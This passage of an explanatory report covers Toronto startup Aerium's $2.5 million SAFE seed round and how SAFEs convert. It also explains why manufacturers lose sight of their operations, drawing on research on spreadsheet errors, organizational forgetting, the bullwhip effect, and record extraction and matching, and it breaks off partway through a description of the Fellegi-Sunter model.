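# Aerium's $2.5 million seed round and AI for industrial manufacturers

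## The company and what it has disclosed

Aerium is a Toronto startup that sells software to industrial manufacturers and distributors. The software gathers records that these firms keep in many separate places and applies AI to them to monitor the business and handle routine tasks. On Friday, 16 October 2026, the company announced $2.5 million USD ($3.6 million CAD) in seed funding. A seed round is an early sale of a stake in a startup, usually to pay for developing its first product and finding customers. Nearly everything public about Aerium comes from one article published that day on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. *McKinsey alumni raise $2.5 million USD to build AI for industrial manufacturers* (Scott, 2026) draws on an interview with Aerium's chief executive, Adam Trotman.

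The money came from Gutter Capital, a New York venture firm, and from angel investors, who are individuals investing their own money. Aerium has not named the angels. Scott calls them "strategic", which in venture finance usually means that they bring industry contacts or expertise as well as money. Gutter Capital (2026) announced its third fund, of $75 million, in June. The investors used a simple agreement for future equity, or SAFE, under which they pay now for shares that the company will issue at a later financing. The round closed in July, so Aerium had already had the money for about three months when the round was publicized in October.

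Trotman founded the company with a friend, Michael Dawes. Both have parents who worked in manufacturing, and Trotman told BetaKit that they knew the sector from a young age. Both became analysts in the Toronto office of McKinsey & Company, the management consultancy, where they built software and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) for industrial manufacturing clients. They left in 2025 because they wanted to do more technical work on their own. Their experience is relevant, but a consultant builds for one client at a time and bills for the hours, while a software company has to sell much the same product repeatedly. The founders' published biographies contain no evidence of whether they can do that.

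### The product as Aerium describes it

Aerium wants to solve what Trotman calls "the coordination and visibility" problem. He said manufacturers and distributors typically have information spread across Excel spreadsheets, emails and employees' heads, so they cannot see "the full picture" of their business. Aerium's platform connects to a customer's existing systems, gathers the data, corrects errors and inconsistencies in it, and puts it in one place. Aerium runs AI agents and custom machine-learning models on this central store to monitor the customer's operations and automate tasks.

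A manufacturer's "existing systems" would ordinarily include an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, though Trotman did not use that term. ERP software records a firm's orders, stock, purchases and accounts. A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past data to predict a quantity or sort cases. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that uses software tools over several steps to complete a task.

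A hypothetical order shows how ERP systems, machine-learning models and AI agents differ. Suppose a pump maker orders 400 castings from a foundry. The ERP system records the part number, quantity, price and promised delivery date. A machine-learning model trained on the foundry's past deliveries might estimate that the order will arrive nine days late, but somebody still has to act on that estimate. An AI agent could then search the pump maker's email for messages from the foundry, check which customer orders depend on the castings, and draft a message asking for a new date. A poor prediction misleads whoever reads it, while an agent with permission to send messages or place orders can make a mistake that reaches a supplier before anyone at the pump maker notices.

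The October article leaves open which tasks Aerium's agents carry out and whether an employee approves each step. It is also unclear whether "custom" machine-learning models means that Aerium trains a separate model for every customer or adjusts a common one. The choice matters commercially because training a separate model generally takes more of an engineer's time for each new sale.

Trotman told BetaKit that the goal is not to replace people's work but to capture what a firm's employees know and make it easier for the people running the business to interpret, at a time when experienced staff are retiring and firms are short of capacity. This is consistent with automating tasks, at least where a firm cannot fill the posts that its retiring employees leave. But it is a statement of intent. Customers decide how to use the time they save, and Aerium has published nothing about staffing at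 the firms that have installed its software.

### Customers and staff

Aerium is targeting manufacturers of equipment, specialty chemicals and metal parts, as well as distributors. (Specialty chemicals, such as adhesives and coatings, are bought for a particular function, unlike bulk commodities.) According to Scott, the startup has already deployed its technology with "a handful of customers". Details are available for only one, a global manufacturer of transformers whose name Aerium has withheld. Transformers here are the electrical devices that raise or lower voltage on a power grid, not the neural-network design of the same name.

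A global manufacturer is a notable customer for such a young company. How notable is unclear without more details, because "deployed" could mean a paid contract across many factories or a free trial in one purchasing department.

Aerium is tiny. It recently hired its first employee and plans to hire "a few more" forward-deployed engineers, who work with customers to fit the software to their operations, before the end of 2026. The phrase suggests that the first employee is also one, though Trotman did not say so. If the first employee did join only recently, the two founders probably did most of the early installations themselves. That would be normal at this stage, but it would make the existing deployments weak evidence of how well the product works when others install it. Trotman hopes Aerium will become the next Siemens, Honeywell or Emerson.

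### A narrower description in a directory

F4, a venture capital fund manager, also lists Aerium in its online company directory. The entry describes the product as "supply chain intelligence" for manufacturers and distributors, used to monitor prices, automate purchasing and identify savings. These uses all concern what a firm buys. The October description has the same intended customers but covers their operations in general, without singling out purchasing.

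The two short texts only weakly support the inference that Aerium began with a purchasing tool and has since broadened its pitch. The directory entry is undated, so it may not be the older of the two. It also names no author, and Aerium may not have written it, since F4's entry on itself carries a notice that an "AI research engine" is building the profile. The October wording is mostly a journalist's summary. Two writers could have described the same software, one in more general terms than the other, and price monitoring may well still be one of its functions.

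If the pitch did broaden, the product would be harder for a customer to judge. A customer can check a purchasing tool fairly simply by comparing the prices it paid for parts before and after adopting the tool. Better visibility across a whole business is harder to measure, and the customer would have to decide in advance which delays, shortages or hours of work it expected the software to reduce.

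### What remains undisclosed

Neither the interview nor the directory entry includes Aerium's valuation, revenue, prices or exact number of customers, or the name of a customer who could confirm what the software does. Aerium has not said which language models its agents run on, how it connects to customers' systems, or how it decides that two records refer to the same part or supplier. There are also no measured results, such as a fall in late deliveries or purchasing costs at a customer. Seed-stage companies often don't disclose such details, and their absence is not evidence that the product fails to work, but it leaves outsiders with only the company's word for what the product does. The later technical sections therefore explain how systems of this kind generally work, and Aerium's may be built differently.

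The Toronto startup can also be confused with AERIUM Analytics, an older Canadian firm. According to its *Providing drone tech solutions to the most complex industries in the world*, AERIUM Analytics dates from 2016 and supplies drone technology to sectors including forestry, energy and mining. Its chief executive is Jordan Cicoria. National Research Council Canada's *Grants and Contributions* record lists a contribution to AERIUM Analytics Inc, at a Calgary address, under a clean technology programme. That funding is separate from the $2.5 million that the Toronto startup raised.

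## How the $2.5 million investment works

If Aerium used a standard SAFE, its investors do not own any of the company yet. Y Combinator, the American startup investor that introduced the SAFE in 2013, publishes the contract and a guide to using it, but Aerium's own terms are not public.

### From cash to shares

An investor and a company agree on the size of the investment and, usually, on a valuation cap, which is the highest company valuation at which the SAFE turns into shares. They sign the SAFE, and the investor sends the money. According to Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide*, "technically nothing" happens after that until the company raises a priced round, finds a buyer or shuts down. The company pays no interest and has no repayment deadline. Under the standard contract, Y Combinator's *Safe (Simple Agreement for Future Equity)* (2023), the investor has no vote until the company issues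 the shares. Investors sometimes negotiate extra rights in a side letter, and Aerium's investors may have done so.

In a priced round, a company sells new preferred shares at a fixed valuation. If the company closes or is sold, preferred shareholders are generally paid before the founders, who hold common shares. The SAFE converts into shares automatically in a priced round, however small the round is. The investor's number of shares is the investment divided by the lower of two possible prices per share.

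One candidate comes from the cap. It is the cap divided by the company's total number of shares, counting employees' stock options, the pool of shares reserved for future options, and the shares that the SAFEs themselves will become. If that total is T, the price is cap / T and the investor receives amount × T / cap shares. As a fraction of the total, T cancels out:

ownership = amount invested / valuation cap

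A $1 million investment with a $10 million cap becomes 10% of the company. This calculation applies to the "post-money" SAFE, which Y Combinator introduced in 2018. Here, "post-money" means that the valuation includes all the SAFE money but not the money from the priced round. Under the original version, SAFEs diluted one another, so an investor could not know its percentage without knowing how much the company would later raise from others.

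The other possible conversion price is the one the new investors pay, which applies when they value the company below the cap. If Aerium's cap were $15 million and the next investors valued the company at $10 million before adding their money, the $2.5 million would convert into 25% rather than 16.7%. The new price can also apply when the valuation is slightly above the cap, because new investors usually want a larger option pool and count it when they set their price. In one of Y Combinator's worked examples, an investor puts in $800,000 with an $8 million cap and expects 10%. The next round values the company at $8.8 million before the new money, but the new investors pay $0.6577 a share, compared with about $0.68 under the cap. The original investor converts at the lower price and gets 10.3%. The cap therefore sets a minimum for the investor's share at conversion, and the founders give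 up more if the next round's valuation is low.

### A sale or a closure before conversion

If someone buys Aerium before it raises a priced round, a standard SAFE entitles each investor to the larger of two sums: its money back, or what it would have received as a shareholder after converting at the cap. The two are equal when the sale price equals the cap. With a $15 million cap, a $60 million sale would bring the investors $10 million, a sixth of the price. A $9 million sale would bring them only $1.5 million as shareholders, so they would take their $2.5 million back and leave $6.5 million for the founders and anyone else with shares. (Both examples assume that Aerium has no debts.)

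If Aerium shuts down, the SAFE investors can claim their $2.5 million only after Aerium pays its creditors. If $400,000 remained, the investors would split it in proportion to what they put in, recovering 16 cents on the dollar, and the founders would get nothing. The standard contract requires investors to confirm that they can bear a complete loss.

### What share $2.5 million might buy

The table uses two hypothetical valuation caps to show how much the outcome depends on the actual cap, which is undisclosed. It treats all of Aerium's SAFE investors as one group and ignores changes to the option pool.

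| Valuation cap | Share at conversion | Share after a round selling 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| $35 million | 7.1% | 5.7% |

In the last column, new investors take 20% of the enlarged company, so everyone else's stake falls to 80% of what it was. If a larger option pool took another 10% of the company, the SAFE investors' stake would fall further, to 11.7% or 5.0%.

Aerium has not disclosed its cap or which type of SAFE it used. Y Combinator's *Download the Safe* lists a version with no cap that instead gives the investor a discount on the next round's price, and another with neither a cap nor a discount. With a 20% discount, no cap and a next round valuing Aerium at $30 million before new money, the $2.5 million would convert into about 10.4%. Y Combinator offers only a capped version for companies formed in Canada, but a Toronto startup can incorporate in the United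 States. A capped, post-money SAFE is still the best guess. Carta, whose software keeps ownership records for startups, found that 91% of the SAFEs on its platform in the second quarter of 2026 were post-money, and that 94% of the post-money ones in the first half of the year had a cap.

Those percentages and the $35 million in the table come from Carta's *In the pre-seed market, valuation caps on new SAFEs keep getting bigger* (2026). The $35 million was the median cap on single SAFEs larger than $2.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 40% in a year. The $15 million comes from the 2025 edition of Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* and was the approximate median cap for whole rounds between $1 million and $2.5 million.

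Aerium's round is at the top of the 2025 range. Gutter Capital and the angels invested $2.5 million in total, so no SAFE in the round can have been larger than that. Carta may be using "SAFE" loosely here to mean a whole round. According to its *State of Pre-Seed* (2026), deals above $2.5 million typically combine ten or more SAFEs or convertible notes (loans that turn into shares), and the average instrument of either kind was only $276,000. Either way, the $35 million figure describes larger investments than Aerium's, while the $15 million figure fits on size but is out of date. A cap between the two seems plausible, but this is only a guess from American medians, and individual deals vary widely.

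Aerium calls its SAFE financing a seed round, but Carta generally counts SAFE money as "pre-seed" and treats a seed round as a priced one, which complicates the comparison. Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, reports medians for software companies' seed rounds in the first half of 2026: $4.1 million raised, a valuation of $24.3 million, and 18% of the company sold. Aerium's whole round was well below the median amount raised. Using a SAFE was ordinary for a round of that size. Dowd (2026), in *A disappearing middle*, reports that priced rounds become as common as SAFEs and convertible notes only at about $3 million.

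The round was slightly large by Canadian standards. RBCx, the technology banking arm of Royal Bank of Canada, found that 61 Canadian pre-seed and seed startups raised nearly $190 million CAD in the first quarter of 2026. Both numbers were down 40% from a year earlier. The average seed round held steady at $3 million, according to *Canada's early-stage startup funding is in a sustained decline, RBCx finds* (Scott, 2026). That is presumably in Canadian dollars, since $190 million divided among 61 startups is about $3.1 million each. If so, Aerium's $3.6 million CAD round was about a fifth above average. Matt Roberts of RBCx suggested several possible reasons for the decline, including that founders are looking to the United States for capital. The only investor Aerium has named, presumably its lead, is in the United States.

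### Gutter Capital

Dan Teran and James Gettinger founded Gutter Capital in 2021. Teran had co-founded and run Managed by Q, an office-services startup that he sold to WeWork. Gettinger is a computer scientist and former professional gambler. According to Bush (2023), he developed software to predict athletes' performance, and in 2017 the pair began investing his winnings in startups. They made more than 110 angel investments before raising a fund. Their three funds were $25 million, $44 million and $75 million, in that order, according to Upstarts Media's *Meet Elbow Grease, New York's Scrappiest, Most Promising Startup Accelerator*. Aerium has not said how much of its $2.5 million came from Gutter.

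The firm makes few investments each year and works closely with each company. One partner recruits for them and has filled more than 100 jobs. Another helps with product design and engineering. Recruiting help could be valuable to a company as small as Aerium. But much of Gutter's work with founders happens in its shared office in New York's Chinatown, and Aerium is in Toronto. Teran told Upstarts Media that the partners' capacity is the biggest risk in the firm's accelerator, a short program of investment and coaching.

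That accelerator, Elbow Grease, pays $300,000 for 9% of each company, which implies a valuation of $3.3 million. Aerium is not among the eight companies in the accelerator's first batch, which ran in early 2026, and the second batch began in September, after Aerium's round had closed. Aerium's terms must have been quite different in any case, because $2.5 million at a $3.3 million valuation would have bought three-quarters of the company.

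Gutter Capital says its first two funds rank in the top quarter of funds of the same age, based on benchmarks from the investment adviser Cambridge Associates. It also says, citing Carta's data, that its companies are "twice as likely" as others to move from a seed round to a Series A, the larger priced round that usually follows. It did not give the underlying numbers for either claim. When a firm makes few investments, a handful of successes can double the share of its companies that reach a Series A.

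The fund ranking is also provisional, because a young fund can rank highly on the estimated value of companies it has not yet sold. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* describes results for recent funds as "far from baked in." In Carta's *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance*, the median annual return was 0.5% for funds started in 2021 and 0.1% for those started in 2022, and only about a quarter of the 2021 funds had begun returning money to investors.

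### How long the money could last

Given Aerium's hiring plans, a team of four is a low estimate for the coming year, and a team of eight would mean continued hiring in 2027. The estimates in the table below are based on spending of $240,000 a year on cloud computing, AI models, travel, legal work and an office, plus one of two amounts per person for salary, payroll taxes and benefits. These amounts, in US dollars, are assumptions and don't come from Aerium's accounts. The estimates leave out income from customers.

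| Annual cost per person | Team of four | Team of eight |
|---|---|---|
| $130,000 | 39 months | 23 months |
| $200,000 | 29 months | 16 months |

In the first row, a team of four costs $760,000 a year and a team of eight costs $1.28 million. Counting from July 2026, the money would run out around October 2029 for the smaller team and June 2028 for the larger. With eight people at $200,000 each, it would run out before the end of 2027. The money would last longer if the founders pay themselves little, as founders often do at this stage, or if the company earns revenue. It would run out sooner if installation work for each new customer takes more of an engineer's time than the customer's fees cover.

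A company has to start looking for its next investment before its cash runs out. If Aerium allowed six months for that, a team of eight in the cheaper case would have about 17 months, until the end of 2027, to produce results worth showing investors.

### The chances of reaching a Series A

Most seed companies take longer than that, and many never get there. *Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A* (Walker, 2025) examined 13,466 American startups on Carta. Of those that raised seed money in 2020, 51% had since raised at least a Series A. Of those that raised it in 2022, 24% had done so after about three years. *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (Walker, 2026) reports that no quarterly group of seed startups since the third quarter of 2021 had reached a 30% Series A rate within two years.

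More recent groups are doing somewhat better. Of the companies that raised seed rounds in the third quarter of 2024, 12.9% raised a Series A within a year, the highest share in three years, according to Carta's *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation*. In *Recent Seed Cohorts Are Graduating to Series A Faster*, Walker (2025) expected the 2025 groups to improve on that.

The money flowing into AI has not clearly made it easier for startups to raise a Series A. Early figures from Walker and Neville (2026), in *Carta Data Minute*, show that Series A investment was flat at $12.7 billion between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while seed investment fell from $6.5 billion to $3.8 billion. By November, *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren't getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026) reported a surge in Series A funding but no matching gain for founders. Investors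 can be demanding. Walker quotes one who turned down a company with $1.5 million in annual recurring revenue and $5 million expected the next year, though he adds that other funds might welcome such a company.

The SAFE investors could gain a lot if Aerium raises a Series A, but how much depends heavily on the cap. The median software Series A in Walker's 2026 benchmarks raised $14.4 million at a valuation of $80 million, for 18% of the company. If Aerium matched that, the SAFE investors' $2.5 million would be worth about $10.9 million on paper with a $15 million cap, or $4.7 million with a $35 million cap, again ignoring the option pool.

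None of these rates applies exactly to Aerium. They cover American companies, and if Carta's seed groups consist mainly of priced rounds, they describe companies a step further along than Aerium. Before a Series A, Aerium might raise a priced seed round, which would also convert its SAFEs. If Gutter's claim to double the usual odds held for Aerium, the 24% rate for 2022 companies would become 48%. A company that doesn't raise a Series A hasn't necessarily failed, since it can sell more SAFEs, find a buyer, or stay small enough to live on what its customers pay.

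## Why manufacturers lose sight of their own operations

A single order is enough to show what Trotman means by "the coordination and visibility" problem. Suppose a company has agreed to deliver a large power transformer to an electric utility by 30 June. The transformer needs a set of bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current through the wall of its metal tank. The company has ordered them for 1 April, and once they arrive it needs ten weeks for final assembly, testing and shipping. On 2 March the supplier emails the company's buyer to say that the bushings will be six weeks late. (The company and its numbers are invented, and have nothing to do with Aerium's unnamed transformer customer.)

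### One late part, three dates

The new date, 13 May, is now in one person's inbox. The company's ERP system still shows the old date because the buyer, who has dozens of other orders to chase, hasn't typed in the new one. The production planner works from her own spreadsheet, where she entered 15 April weeks ago because this supplier usually delivers about two weeks late. A salesperson checks the ERP system and assures the utility that everything is on schedule.

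| Who | Source of the date | Bushings expected | Transformer delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Supplier's email | 13 May | 22 July |
| Planner | Her spreadsheet | 15 April | 24 June |
| Salesperson | ERP system | 1 April | 10 June |

The date the buyer has is the only one that means the company will miss the deadline, but the buyer may not know the deadline or how long assembly takes. The planner knows about assembly and the salesperson knows what the company promised, but neither has seen the email.

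The supplier caused the delay, but the company lost time to respond because its records were scattered. Suppose the contract has a penalty of $5,000 for each day the transformer is late, so that 22 days would cost $110,000. A second supplier can deliver bushings in seven weeks for an extra $20,000, and the first will accept a cancellation. If the company switches on 2 March, the bushings arrive on 20 April and the utility gets its transformer on 29 June, a day before the deadline. This saves the company $90,000 after the extra charge. If nobody notices the problem until 1 April, when the bushings fail to arrive, the second supplier can't deliver before 20 May, a week later than the first.

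Putting the three dates side by side would solve the visibility problem. Coordination is harder, because someone still has to decide to spend the $20,000. If the company judges its buyers on the prices they pay, and the penalty comes out of another department's budget, the buyer has a reason to wait even with all the facts. Software can't change how the company judges its buyers, but it can flag the conflict between the dates, provided it can match the email and the ERP entry to the same order.

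Trotman's interview with BetaKit includes no figures for how often this sort of problem leads to late deliveries or lost money. There is better evidence on information kept in spreadsheets and in employees' heads, two of the places he named.

### Errors in spreadsheets

Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, cite earlier work for the well-known figure that about 94% of spreadsheets in use contain faults. The figure appears to come from a review by Raymond Panko, a researcher on spreadsheet errors, of 13 studies from 1995 to 2004. It is based on just 88 spreadsheets, according to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009). Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, points out that such samples could be biased in either direction. Auditors may pick spreadsheets that already look suspicious, or important ones that their users have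 checked with unusual care.

The percentage also depends on how thoroughly the auditors check. In Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), seven field audits covering 367 spreadsheets found errors in only 24%, but the most recent audits, which generally used better methods, found errors in at least 86%.

High figures like these need not mean that people are especially careless. If a fraction p of a spreadsheet's different formulas are wrong, and errors occur independently, then the chance that a spreadsheet with n different formulas contains at least one error is

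1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Pryor puts the share of wrong cells in field audits at 0.38% to 2.5%. Even at the lower rate, a spreadsheet with 200 different formulas would have a 53% chance of containing at least one error. At the higher rate, the chance would be 99%.

*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), an audit of 25 spreadsheets from five organizations, found that correcting many of the errors had little or no effect on the results and that devastating errors were rare. The researchers discussed each suspected error with the person who built the spreadsheet before measuring its effect. Some people and organizations produced spreadsheets with practically no errors. The sample was small, and the researchers treated these findings as hypotheses. But when Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives and senior staff for *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, most could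 recall an error that had led directly to a loss or a bad decision.

The exceptions can be expensive. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) classified 121 publicly reported incidents from 1995 to 2026. Of these, 71 came from wrong formulas, mistyped entries, or mistakes in moving and rearranging data. In 2003, for example, a trader at the power company TransAlta misaligned a set of binding bids while cutting and pasting, which cost the company $24 million. Public reports can't show how often spreadsheets fail, because the press rarely hears about small failures, but they support Thorne and Collins's argument that the size of an error usually matters less than what the organization uses the spreadsheet for.

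Most of this research would not count the planner's 15 April as an error. She typed the date she meant, and it was a sensible estimate until the supplier's email made it obsolete. An auditor could check every formula in her spreadsheet and find nothing wrong. The closest of Thorne and Collins's categories is probably governance, which includes uncontrolled spreadsheets and dependence on one person, and it accounts for only 10 of the 121 incidents. The error rates are therefore weak evidence for Aerium's pitch, because they show that people make mistakes in spreadsheets, while the transformer company's problem is that three people have different information.

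### How much knowledge leaves with people?

The planner's two-week allowance is the kind of knowledge Trotman wants to capture before experienced staff retire. Software could probably infer that rule from the supplier's past delivery dates. But the reason for the rule, for instance that the supplier always serves a larger customer first, might not be recorded anywhere.

Two studies of factory work give very different impressions of how long such knowledge lasts. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple published a study of American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Yards generally became more productive as they built more ships, but the researchers estimated that about a quarter of this accumulated experience was lost each month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3% of its experience left after a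 year (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03).

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) used much more detailed data in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, following about 190,000 cars through one assembly plant over a production year, just after the company had redesigned the car and reorganized the plant. The average number of defects per car fell from about 70 to about 20 in the first eight weeks, and eventually to around 10. Seven weeks after production started, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent one week watching the first. The second shift's cars had slightly fewer defects than the first shift's from the outset, when they should have had far more if the first shift's workers had been carrying the improvements in their heads.

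The evidence on absences is similar. Levitt and colleagues estimated that holding absenteeism at the level of the plant's better periods would have reduced defects by only about 1%. They concluded that much of what the plant had learned was in its equipment and organization. Some of it got there through whiteboards where workers wrote down their team's problems. About every two weeks, managers came round and fixed those they could at a reasonable cost. Once someone has adjusted a badly set tool, the next person to use it benefits without knowing there was ever a problem.

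Later research has also weakened the shipyard result. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used better records from the US National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards built. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller, and he thought the true rate might be zero. Product changes could easily look like forgetting. When the car plant introduced a second version of its car, defects on that version started much higher than on the first, although the workers presumably still knew how to build cars.

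Organizations can forget even when no one leaves. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) used data on ambulance companies to separate staff turnover from the decay of skills among people who stay, and found that the decay was sizable. At two aircraft makers, supervisors and managers filled in for striking line workers. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to their usual levels, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

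The car plant study is the stronger of the two, but it covers only one plant, where the work is unusually easy to learn from. Workers repeat the same operation thousands of times, and computers record many of the defects as they occur. A planner might deal with a particular bushing supplier a few times a year and find out months later whether she judged it correctly. If her predecessor has retired, she also can't turn to him for help, whereas the car plant's second shift could learn from first-shift colleagues who still worked there. A manufacturer therefore probably loses more when an experienced planner or buyer retires than the car plant would when an assembly worker does, though neither study measured planners or buyers.

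The whiteboards are encouraging for Aerium because they show that a company can collect useful knowledge from its employees with very simple tools. But managers had to act on what the workers wrote. A searchable record of everything the planner knows would have helped the plant much less than the repairs did.

Canada's workforce is ageing. In the 2021 census, Statistics Canada found that 21.8% of people of working age were between 55 and 64, the highest share it had recorded. That figure covers the whole economy. For manufacturing, the industry association Canadian Manufacturers & Exporters estimated in 2022 that labour and skills shortages had cost the sector almost $13 billion CAD in a year through lost contracts, late penalties and postponed investment. The estimate came from a survey by a group that lobbies on the issue, taken when employers across the country were struggling to hire.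 It also predates the American tariffs of 2025, so it is a poor guide to the shortage in late 2026. Retirements are more predictable than shortages and continue even when hiring is weak.

### Swings in orders between companies

Poor information also causes trouble between companies. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers diapers at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders to wholesalers and distributors fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated even more. The executives called this the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) illustrate it with the "beer game", in which players acting as retailers, wholesalers and suppliers can't talk to one another and see only the orders from the next player down the chain. The swings in orders grow at every step away from the customer.

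This can happen even when everybody follows a sensible rule. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues analyze a company that forecasts demand by averaging demand over the last p periods. Each period, it orders enough to bring its stock up to L times that average, where L is the lead time, the number of periods between placing an order and receiving the goods.

Take a distributor of small transformers, the kind that utilities mount on poles, with a lead time of two weeks and a ten-week average. It normally sells 100 a week. One week it sells 110. The average rises by 1 and the target stock by 2, so the distributor orders 112: 110 to replace what it sold and 2 to reach the new target. Ten weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls again, and the distributor orders only 98. If D is one week's demand and D′ is demand p weeks before that, the order is

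(1 + L/p) × D − (L/p) × D′

When demand in one week is independent of demand in another, the variance of the orders (a standard measure of how widely they fluctuate) is the variance of demand multiplied by

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 10, that is 1.48. The transformer maker forecasts from the distributor's orders in the same way, and its bushing supplier forecasts from the transformer maker's orders. After three stages, the variance of orders is at least 1.48³, or about 3.24, times the variance of the utilities' demand. This is a minimum because the formula gives a lower bound when companies forecast from one another's orders or base their safety stock on how uncertain demand has been.

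Now suppose the distributor shares its sales data, so all three companies forecast from what utilities buy. The variance then depends on the combined lead time of six weeks and is 1 + 12/10 + 72/100 = 2.92. Sharing the data reduces the variance by about 10% but doesn't remove the effect, because each company still adds its own stock adjustment to the order it receives.

Sharing is worth far more when lead times are long, as this comparison for three stages and a ten-week average shows.

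| Lead time at each stage | Order variance without sharing (at least) | Order variance with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3.24 | 2.92 |
| 5 weeks | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| 10 weeks | 125 | 25 |

A steadier forecast can help more than sharing data. If each company in the two-week case averaged over 20 weeks instead of 10, the variance would fall to about 1.8, with or without shared data. But they would be slower to notice a real change in demand.

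The model assumes fixed lead times, so it can't represent a supplier that is suddenly six weeks late. It also assumes that companies can return excess stock for free, although Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this made little difference to their results. The very large numbers in the last row are still somewhat suspect, because orders that volatile would often be negative. The model suits products that companies keep in stock, but a manufacturer that builds a large transformer to a utility's specification orders bushings for that job, not to bring its stock back up to a target level.

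Shortages cause another kind of swing. Buyers who expect a supplier to ration a scarce part according to order size have a reason to order more than they need, and the supplier then mistakes the inflated orders for real demand. Software that warned every transformer maker of a bushing shortage sooner might make this worse if they all responded by ordering extra.

Trotman says Aerium's platform connects to the systems of the company that buys it. That could have shown the supplier's email to the planner and the salesperson. It would not give the transformer maker its distributors' sales figures, which the distributors would have to agree to share.

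## Gathering and matching a manufacturer's records

Software that shows the supplier's email to the planner and the salesperson has to collect the email, identify the date in it and match that date to the right purchase order. The steps below are typical of such software, but Aerium's may differ.

### Connecting to the sources

An ERP system is the easiest source because its data is already in tables. The software gets records through an API, which lets one program request data from another, or loads files that the ERP system exports on a schedule. After the first full copy, it usually fetches only new and changed records. It has to check for deletions separately, or an order that someone deletes from the ERP system will stay open in the copy.

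Genius ERP, a software vendor, acknowledges that much important data starts in emails, spreadsheets and customer requests, and that someone has to read it before a manufacturer can use it. Software can collect email through the mail provider if an administrator permits it, and spreadsheets from a shared drive. If a planner keeps her spreadsheet on her own laptop, the software can't collect it until she moves it.

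Spreadsheets also change without warning. Suppose the bushing supplier sends a weekly list of open orders with the delivery date in column F, and one week inserts a column for the shipping date just before the delivery date. A program that always reads column F will load shipping dates as delivery dates. Nothing will look wrong, because they are all valid dates. A program that reads the column headings would avoid this mistake, but it should still pause for a person to review any heading it has no rule for.

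### Extracting and standardizing fields

The next step is to turn documents and messages into named fields, such as order number, part, quantity and promised date. With a scanned invoice, one program often converts the image to text before a language model picks out the fields. Any mistake in the conversion carries through to the language model, as *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) points out. This is less of a problem with models that read the page image directly.

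Software can misread even a legible email. The supplier wrote on 2 March that the bushings would be six weeks late. The delay runs from the promised date of 1 April, so they should arrive on 13 May. If the software counts from the date of the email instead, it gets 13 April, which would put the transformer at the utility on 22 June, comfortably before the deadline. The planner would have little reason to question that date, because it is close to her own estimate of 15 April. The software can get the date right only if it finds the purchase order first, so extraction partly depends on matching.

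The best systems extract most values correctly. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents using the F1 score, which falls when a system returns wrong values or leaves values out. LlamaExtract came first with 95.6%. The researchers work for the company that sells it, but OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, was close behind at 93.6%. On supply-chain and similar transactional documents, Anthropic's Claude Code scored highest, with 99.0%.

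Long lists caused some of the worst errors. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those over 50 pages, mainly because it left out whole rows. If a supplier lists 300 late orders and the software loads only 120, nothing about those 120 will show that the rest are missing. On dense forms, systems tended to invent values for blank fields or put a date or amount in the wrong field. Ferguson, Pennington and Kiela (2026) found, in a separate benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, that no model they tested produced valid output for a financial form with 369 fields.

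Even a 99% score leaves many documents with a mistake. If each value has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, an order confirmation with 20 values has an 82% chance of being entirely right. At 95.6% per value, the chance is 41%. Errors probably cluster in difficult documents, so more documents would be flawless than these figures suggest. Checking the extracted values is still slow. LlamaExtract scored 84.9% at citing the right page for a value, but only 46.4% at marking the right words on that page.

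The software then puts the extracted values into a common form, converting 145,000 V to 145 kV and treating "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same word. Quantities need their units, because one set of bushings in the supplier's file may be three separate bushings in the ERP system. A date such as 04/05 could mean 4 May or 5 April, but other dates in the same file may show which format it uses, since 13/05 can only be 13 May. Keeping the original text beside the converted value lets someone reverse a bad conversion.

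### Matching two descriptions of a bushing

If the email includes the purchase order number, matching is a simple lookup, but often the records share no identifier. Suppose the planner's spreadsheet lists an "oil-paper bushing 145 kV 1250 A" from supplier 2083, while the ERP system has a "BUSHING OIP 145KV 1250A" from supplier 4471. (OIP stands for oil-impregnated paper, the insulation inside the bushing.) These entries could describe the same part from a supplier the company registered twice, or similar parts from two suppliers.

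Comparing every record in one list with every record in another is impractical, because two lists of 20,000 parts each make 400 million pairs. Software therefore uses blocking, which groups records that might match and compares only those within the same group. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, explain that blocking automatically rules out matches between records in different groups. If someone filed the planner's bushing under "insulators", the software may never compare it with the right entry.

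For the comparison itself, many programs still use a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. One of them is Splink, free software from the UK Ministry of Justice, whose guide *The Fellegi-Sunter model* sets out the formulas. Each field has two probabilities:

m = the chance that the field agrees when the records refer to the same thing

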